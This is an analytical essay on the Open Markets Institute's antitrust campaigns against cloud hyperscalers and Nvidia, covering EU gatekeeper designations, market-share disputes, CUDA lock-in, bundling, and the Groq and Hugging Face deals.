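The US government went further in June 2026. Verdi recounts that it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful AI models, and dropped the restrictions by the end of the month. This makes Europe's fear of a cut-off reasonable, but a European cloud would not have restored access to an American model.

### Profits and the demand for AI

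Citing Ofcom's 2023 study of the British market, the institute writes that the dominant providers' consistent profit margins of around 20–40% demonstrate "a clear and sustained lack of competition". A margin is profit as a share of revenue, and it means little in a business that needs so much capital. Suppose a cloud provider makes $30 of profit a year on $100 of revenue. If its data centres cost $120, it earns 25% a year on its investment. If they cost $400, it earns 7.5%, which many investors would find disappointing. The range also can't describe all three hyperscalers, because Google's cloud was still losing money in the years before Ofcom's study.

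Returns on capital are better evidence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns above their cost of capital for years. This supports the institute's conclusion about those two companies, though some of the profit may be a reward for having invested early.

The institute was also doubtful about AI itself. In July 2025 it wrote that large training runs were showing diminishing returns and that profitable uses "remain elusive", citing press articles from June and November 2024. Later evidence counts against these claims. Cloud spending has since grown fast, especially on generative AI services, and the models have kept improving. Verdi reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in its first weeks.

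Rapid revenue growth does not guarantee a good return on the money going into data centres. But the institute's doubts never fitted well with the rest of its case, because if small, cheap models were about to make huge data centres unnecessary, it would matter less who owned them. Later events weaken the institute's warning against planning for large-scale AI and strengthen its argument that access to computing is worth regulating.

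### What governments have done

The institute had little success in Washington. In March 2025 it offered the White House an "alternative approach" to AI policy. The AI Action Plan that followed prioritised modernising the electricity grid and loosening energy permits, which Nie and colleagues regard as a victory for the technology companies. The institute also backed a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, on competition in the cloud and AI services that the military buys, and repeated the CrowdStrike example in its statement on the bill.

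It asked the EU for seven things in July 2025:

- a ban on egress fees, tying, unfair licences and technical barriers to switching
- standard data formats and interfaces
- a duty to make clouds work with one another
- equal access and pricing
- a single marketplace where customers can compare offers for basic computing
- reports on how much computing capacity providers have
- public contracts that favour open standards and reserve a share for smaller, particularly European, providers

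The request for capacity reports came from a workshop the month before, where it became clear that nobody knew how much computing capacity Europe had. It is the easiest of the seven to defend because even opponents of the other six need this figure.

The EU had already dealt with part of the first request. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, bans charges for switching providers starting in January 2027. As the institute complained, the ban covers only customers who leave a provider completely, but the act also limits egress fees to the provider's cost for customers who use two clouds at once. If the hyperscalers' costs are close to what smaller competitors charge, that limit could cut the highest egress fees by 80% to 90%, based on Ofcom's comparison.

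The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It would reserve a small portion of sensitive government contracts for European cloud companies, according to Verdi, who calls none of the package's provisions revolutionary. This measure is a modest version of what the institute requested on public contracts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the final text.

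Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud computing was not working well. Its inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it set rules of conduct for each company. The group did not propose a breakup.

The institute came closest to its goal under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for large "gatekeepers". In July 2025 it asked the Commission to designate the dominant cloud providers as gatekeepers, and that November the Commission opened investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Von Thun and Colville then urged the Commission to move faster, investigate Google separately and impose a formal duty of fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access. According to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets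 Act* (2026), the Commission reached a preliminary view in June 2026 that both clouds should count as gatekeepers because they were the two largest in the EU, even though they fell below the act's usual thresholds. Those thresholds include 45 million monthly users, a measure better suited to social networks than to services sold to businesses.

The Commission made the designations final on 8 December 2026. They are its first for cloud services, and the companies have six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. Amazon will appeal, and Microsoft has criticised the decision to leave out Google, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft and the institute want similar things on Google.

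The designations may change less than the institute hopes, because the EU wrote the act mainly with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The institute itself warned in 2025 that the obligations would probably need changing to fit the cloud, and the Commission has been studying that question in a separate investigation. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, prefers rules that give all customers more choice to rules aimed at individual firms. It wrote its paper for the Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google. A forced sale is still a distant prospect, because the act allows one only after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules, which normally means at least three findings against it within eight years.

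## The calls to investigate Nvidia

Nvidia alone sells most of the GPUs that train and run AI models.

On 30 July 2024, ten groups wrote to Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, to support an investigation of Nvidia that he was reportedly planning. The signatories were Demand Progress Education Fund, Blue Future, the Economic Security Project, Fair Vote UK, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, NextGen Competition, the Open Markets Institute, P Street, the Revolving Door Project and the Tech Oversight Project. They alleged that Nvidia sells chips, networking and software as a package, decides who gets scarce chips, stops customers from dealing with competitors and uses access to chips to gain stakes in AI companies. They also accused it of getting around export controls on sales to China.

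The institute and eight other groups, again including Demand Progress Education Fund, wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General on 18 December 2024. They argued that state lawsuits could complement the federal investigation and produce remedies suited to local harms, according to *Groups Urge State AGs to Bring Antitrust Cases Against Nvidia* (Moore, 2024). The timing mattered because Kanter was about to leave with the Biden administration, and state attorneys general can bring cases regardless of who is president.

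Both calls are joint letters. The institute has written under its own name about Nvidia's takeovers and the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for themselves.

### What Nvidia has a share of

The July letter puts Nvidia's share at 80% of the world GPU market and 98% of the data-centre GPU market. The 98% figure comes from a study covering 2023, when Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs. The figure excludes Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which do the same work but are not GPUs.

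In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the Open Markets Institute wrote that Nvidia held 90% of the market for GPUs, which it described as the chips that equip data centres for AI. It cited a Yahoo Finance article about the third quarter of 2024. That number almost certainly measures graphics cards for personal computers, which people buy mostly to play games. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal treat data-centre and PC GPUs as separate markets in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They put the PC market share of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics cards, at 12% in early 2024 and 8% a year later, with almost nothing for Intel. A 90% share for Nvidia in late 2024 is consistent with those figures. The 88% that Moore gives for "the total market for GPU chips" also matches the PC figure for early 2024.

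The mistake barely weakens the institute's case, because the senators also put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%. A larger uncertainty is how to count the chips that cloud companies make for their own use. Jack FitzGerald, writing in the institute's *Corner Newsletter* in February 2026, gave Nvidia about 85% of the market for AI chips. This is probably the best estimate for 2026, but FitzGerald did not say whether it includes Google's and Amazon's chips. Those companies mostly rent theirs out or use them internally, so there are few sales to count.

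Suppose Nvidia makes 90 of every 100 data-centre GPUs, AMD and others make the other ten, and the cloud companies install their own chips with as much computing power as another 25 GPUs. Nvidia's share is then 90 out of 125, or 72%. American courts have often inferred monopoly power from shares of that size, so Nvidia would have trouble denying that it has such power, whether or not the cloud companies' chips are counted.

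### What a case would have to prove

A monopoly is legal in the United States if a company wins it with a better product, and high prices alone are not an offence. The Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. FitzGerald cites an estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. The production cost leaves out years of research, but the gap is still good evidence of market power. It does not show how Nvidia got that power.

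One possible offence is tying, for which the government would typically have to show that Nvidia has power over one product and uses that power to make customers take a separate one. Fortune (2024) lists four provisions that the government can use against tying: sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, section 3 of the Clayton Act and section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### Bundles

Nvidia openly sells complete systems in which its own networking equipment connects its chips. It allegedly also charges customers more for the chips if they don't buy the networking equipment. Suppose a company needs $30 million of Nvidia's chips and can buy the network from Nvidia for $3 million or from a rival for $2.5 million. If Nvidia adds 5% to the price of the chips for customers who choose the rival, the company would pay $1.5 million more for the chips to save $500,000 on the network.

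Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Justice Department officials asked whether Nvidia gives better prices and supply to customers who buy complete systems or use only its technology. No public document shows Nvidia doing this. According to TechCentral, investigators approached several of Nvidia's competitors for details. Competitors are well placed to know about lost sales, but they also gain if the government acts against Nvidia.

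The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, replies in *The DOJ and Nvidia* that bundles are common and gives Apple's devices and services as an example. The comparison doesn't help Nvidia much, because the law on tying depends on the seller's power over the first product. The think tank accepts this elsewhere in the analysis and says the Justice Department should bring a case if Nvidia is using a monopoly in chips to tie in other services.

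The institute's most specific argument about bundles concerns Run:ai, a start-up whose software shares out work among a customer's GPUs. In December 2024, *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* announced a submission by the institute and eight partner groups. They feared that, after the purchase, Nvidia would tie the software to its own chips or withhold it from customers who use other companies' chips. Nvidia had promised to keep the software open source, which would let others adapt a copy for rival chips, but the institute urged the Commission not to trust the promise. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, Lavin called this a missed opportunity.

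### CUDA

A GPU is fast because it does thousands of small calculations at once, so programmers have to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, supplies tools for this and many ready-made routines. Companies that have built their programs on CUDA have to rewrite and test parts of their code before they can use another maker's chips.

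CUDA deters small customers from switching much more than it deters Google or Amazon. If rewriting the software takes 20 engineers a year at $300,000 each, it costs $6 million. A start-up that needs $10 million of chips would switch only if the alternative were more than 60% cheaper, while for a company that needs $1 billion of chips, a saving of 0.6% would be enough.

The allegation of dependence has better evidence than the others. In a June 2024 study, the French competition authority expressed concern about the AI industry's reliance on CUDA. Kirkwood reads the study as concluding that Nvidia was probably abusing its position, but a sector-wide study identifies risks and does not find a company guilty. The authority had raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 and later confirmed that it was investigating the company.

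Even complete dependence on Nvidia would not settle an American case, because the law rarely requires a company to make its products work with a rival's. Prosecutors would also need to show other conduct, such as contract terms that punish customers for switching. *China isn’t the boogie man in the Nvidia Saga* (2026), a statement by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, calls on Nvidia to match AMD's commitments to open standards. That would help customers whether or not Nvidia has broken the law. The group also describes AMD as Nvidia's only competitor, which leaves out Google and Amazon.

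### Scarce chips

When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia has to choose who waits. It acknowledges favouring customers that can start using the chips quickly, and Huang, its chief executive, presents this as a way to prevent hoarding. The rule helps large companies with finished data centres at the expense of start-ups, even if Nvidia doesn't want to punish anyone. In a letter published in September 2024, Senator Warren complained that "opaque and preferential allocation" was starving start-ups of chips.

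The more serious accusation is that Nvidia makes customers wait if they also buy from competitors. The fear of a delay could be enough to keep customers from doing so, even without a threat from Nvidia. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 chips and could save $5 million by buying 1,000 of them from AMD. If Nvidia then delivered the other 9,000 three months late, and each would have earned $2 an hour, the company would lose about $39 million. Even a one-in-seven chance of that delay would make it better off buying only from Nvidia. This also makes the accusation hard to prove, because the customer changes its plans before Nvidia does anything.

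The July letter's evidence on this is thin. The groups claimed that Nvidia contractually blocks customers from doing business with competitors, but they cited an article about the GeForce Partner Program, a marketing scheme for makers of gaming graphics cards, which Nvidia launched and dropped in 2018. The senators' 2026 letter mentions investigations into whether Nvidia favours companies in which it owns shares, but its source is a newspaper article by the institute's von Thun, so the letter adds no independent support to the institute's case.

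### Investments in customers

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, found that Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds involving 241 companies between 2021 and 2025. Nvidia made its largest commitment in September 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install millions of Nvidia's chips in new data centres. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (August 2026) described reports that Nvidia was also discussing almost $250 billion in financial guarantees for OpenAI.

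High profit margins make such deals attractive to Nvidia. FitzGerald gives its gross margin as 73.4%, so chips that sell for $100 cost it about $27 to supply. If Nvidia invests $100 in a start-up that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, it has paid $27 for shares worth $100. A competitor with a 50% margin would pay $50 for the same shares. But this advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold them to another customer for $100 in cash.

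The deals are public, but the claim that they exclude competitors is an inference, and OpenAI's behaviour counts against it. Two weeks after its agreement with Nvidia, OpenAI agreed to use tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD's chips, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025). Smaller companies may have less freedom to buy from Nvidia's competitors. Demand Progress, acting independently of the institute, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the OpenAI partnership.

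Investors have a different worry, which is that if OpenAI could not pay its bills, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that when Nvidia was considering another OpenAI deal in July 2026, the cost of insuring its bonds against default rose more within a day than it had since active trading began the previous November. This risk is a reason for financial regulators to pay attention, but it is not evidence of a monopoly offence.

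### The defence and the hyperscalers' own chips

Nvidia attributes its position to "decades of investment and innovation" and says its products are available in every cloud and customers can choose whatever suits them. American Action Forum adds that Nvidia entered the market early and built a large community of programmers.

Huang claimed in 2024 that competitors' chips would be too expensive even if they were free. This could be true. Suppose the building, electricity and other equipment cost $40,000 per chip over its life. An Nvidia chip that costs $30,000 and does twice the work of a rival's would then cost $70,000 to buy and run, or $35,000 per unit of work, while the free chip would cost $40,000. A customer might therefore choose Nvidia even without lock-in. But the difficulty of leaving CUDA would add to Nvidia's advantage, so it's impossible to tell from sales alone how much of that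 advantage comes from better chips.

The think tanks also warned against the investigation itself. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that it conflicted with the $52.7 billion Congress had provided for semiconductors. But that money is for making chips in the United States, and Nvidia designs chips that other companies make. American Action Forum feared that the uncertainty could reduce Nvidia's research and discourage it from making deals. Since then Nvidia has made its largest deal and reached a market value of about $5 trillion, so any such effect has been hard to see.

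Nvidia's best evidence that competition works comes from companies the institute wants to restrain. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Amazon offers a chip called Trainium, and its $11 billion data centre in Indiana is the largest cluster without Nvidia chips, according to FitzGerald. Microsoft plans to rely largely on its own Maia chip.

Their size makes this worthwhile. At the prices FitzGerald cites, a company that could make an equally good chip for $6,400 would save up to $33,600 on each one. A hyperscaler that installs 100,000 would save up to $3.4 billion, easily enough to pay for a design team. A small cloud company that installs 1,000 would save up to $34 million, which probably would not be enough. The institute recognised Google, Amazon and Meta as competitors to Nvidia in December 2024, when it listed them among the chip suppliers that the Run:ai purchase might shut out.

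FitzGerald replies that their chips do little for anyone else. Google rents out TPUs through its cloud but does not sell them, FitzGerald writes, so an AI company that adapts its software to them comes to depend on Google instead of Nvidia. FitzGerald suggests that the EU's rules on switching between clouds should also cover hardware, and sees little prospect of the chips reaching competitors while chip design and cloud services stay "under the same roof".

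This is a good reply when a customer has already adapted its software. But a start-up that hasn't chosen yet can bargain with both Nvidia and Google, just as cloud customers can bargain before they sign a contract.

The institute's plan to split clouds from their owners would not necessarily end this competition. If Amazon's cloud became independent and kept Trainium, it would need cheap chips just as much and have as many customers. Splitting Google would be harder because its AI models also use TPUs, so either the models or the chips would end up in a different company from the cloud. An independent TPU company would have good reason to sell to everyone, which would put more pressure on Nvidia than Google does now, but it would also lose its guaranteed customer.

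### Groq and Hugging Face

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to Groq, which designed inference chips. In return it received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees, including Jonathan Ross, its founder and chief executive. Groq continues to exist. The Justice Department began an inquiry soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to the *New York Times*, cited in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

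Companies have to report large mergers in advance, and the government can sue to block them. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, and a non-exclusive licence does not normally transfer control of a company. Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal rule that requires enforcers to disregard arrangements made to avoid reporting and to judge a deal by its substance. To use the rule, the department would have to prove that the purpose was to avoid reporting. Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal.

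There is more evidence that the Groq deal reduced competition than there is for any of the older allegations. The senators themselves consider Nvidia's position weaker in inference. They cite a Reuters report that OpenAI had been discussing Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's and that the talks ended after the deal. By 16 March 2026 Nvidia had announced an inference processor based on Groq's technology. In principle AMD could buy the same licence, but it would not get the engineers who know how to improve the design.

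Nvidia told the *Times* that the deal shows the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. A $20 billion payment should indeed encourage investors to back other chip start-ups. But if the usual reward is a sale to Nvidia, investors will back companies that Nvidia might want to buy, which are not always the ones most likely to replace it.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a more ordinary takeover. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay almost $13 billion for the company, which runs a widely used platform where developers share and test AI models. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* cited a Reuters report that the Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competitors. Nvidia could, for example, have popular models work on its own chips at release and on AMD's a month later. No such delay has been reported, but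 the department can examine the risk before the companies merge, which it could not do with Groq.

In July 2026 the Open Markets Institute wrote in its newsletter that the Trump administration had "all but" suspended federal antitrust enforcement. The two inquiries suggest that this claim was overstated, at least for Nvidia, although neither had led to a public complaint by early December 2026.

### A break-up

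Senator Warren told CNBC on 3 December 2026, "Maybe we'd like to see these guys broken up," according to The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?* (2026). Her immediate concern was whether Huang had misled the public, investors and the government over Nvidia chips reaching China, rather than CUDA or bundles. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him about this the same day, and he denied lying. Curi (2026), in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*, adds that Warren considers Nvidia's importance to the economy a reason in itself to break it up.

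Under current law, neither argument would be enough to break up Nvidia. Courts can break up a company to remedy an antitrust violation, but export and securities offences carry other penalties, and it is not illegal for a company to be important. Warren expects to lead the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027 and could then pursue subpoenas, but the Judiciary Committee handles antitrust law.

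A break-up would also need a sensible way to divide the company. Selling the networking business would end the incentive to bundle it with chips but would leave Nvidia's share of AI chips unchanged. Moving CUDA into a separate company would do more, because its new owner could earn money by supporting AMD's chips. But Nvidia's engineers develop the chips and the software together, so customers would lose some of the performance that led many of them to choose Nvidia.
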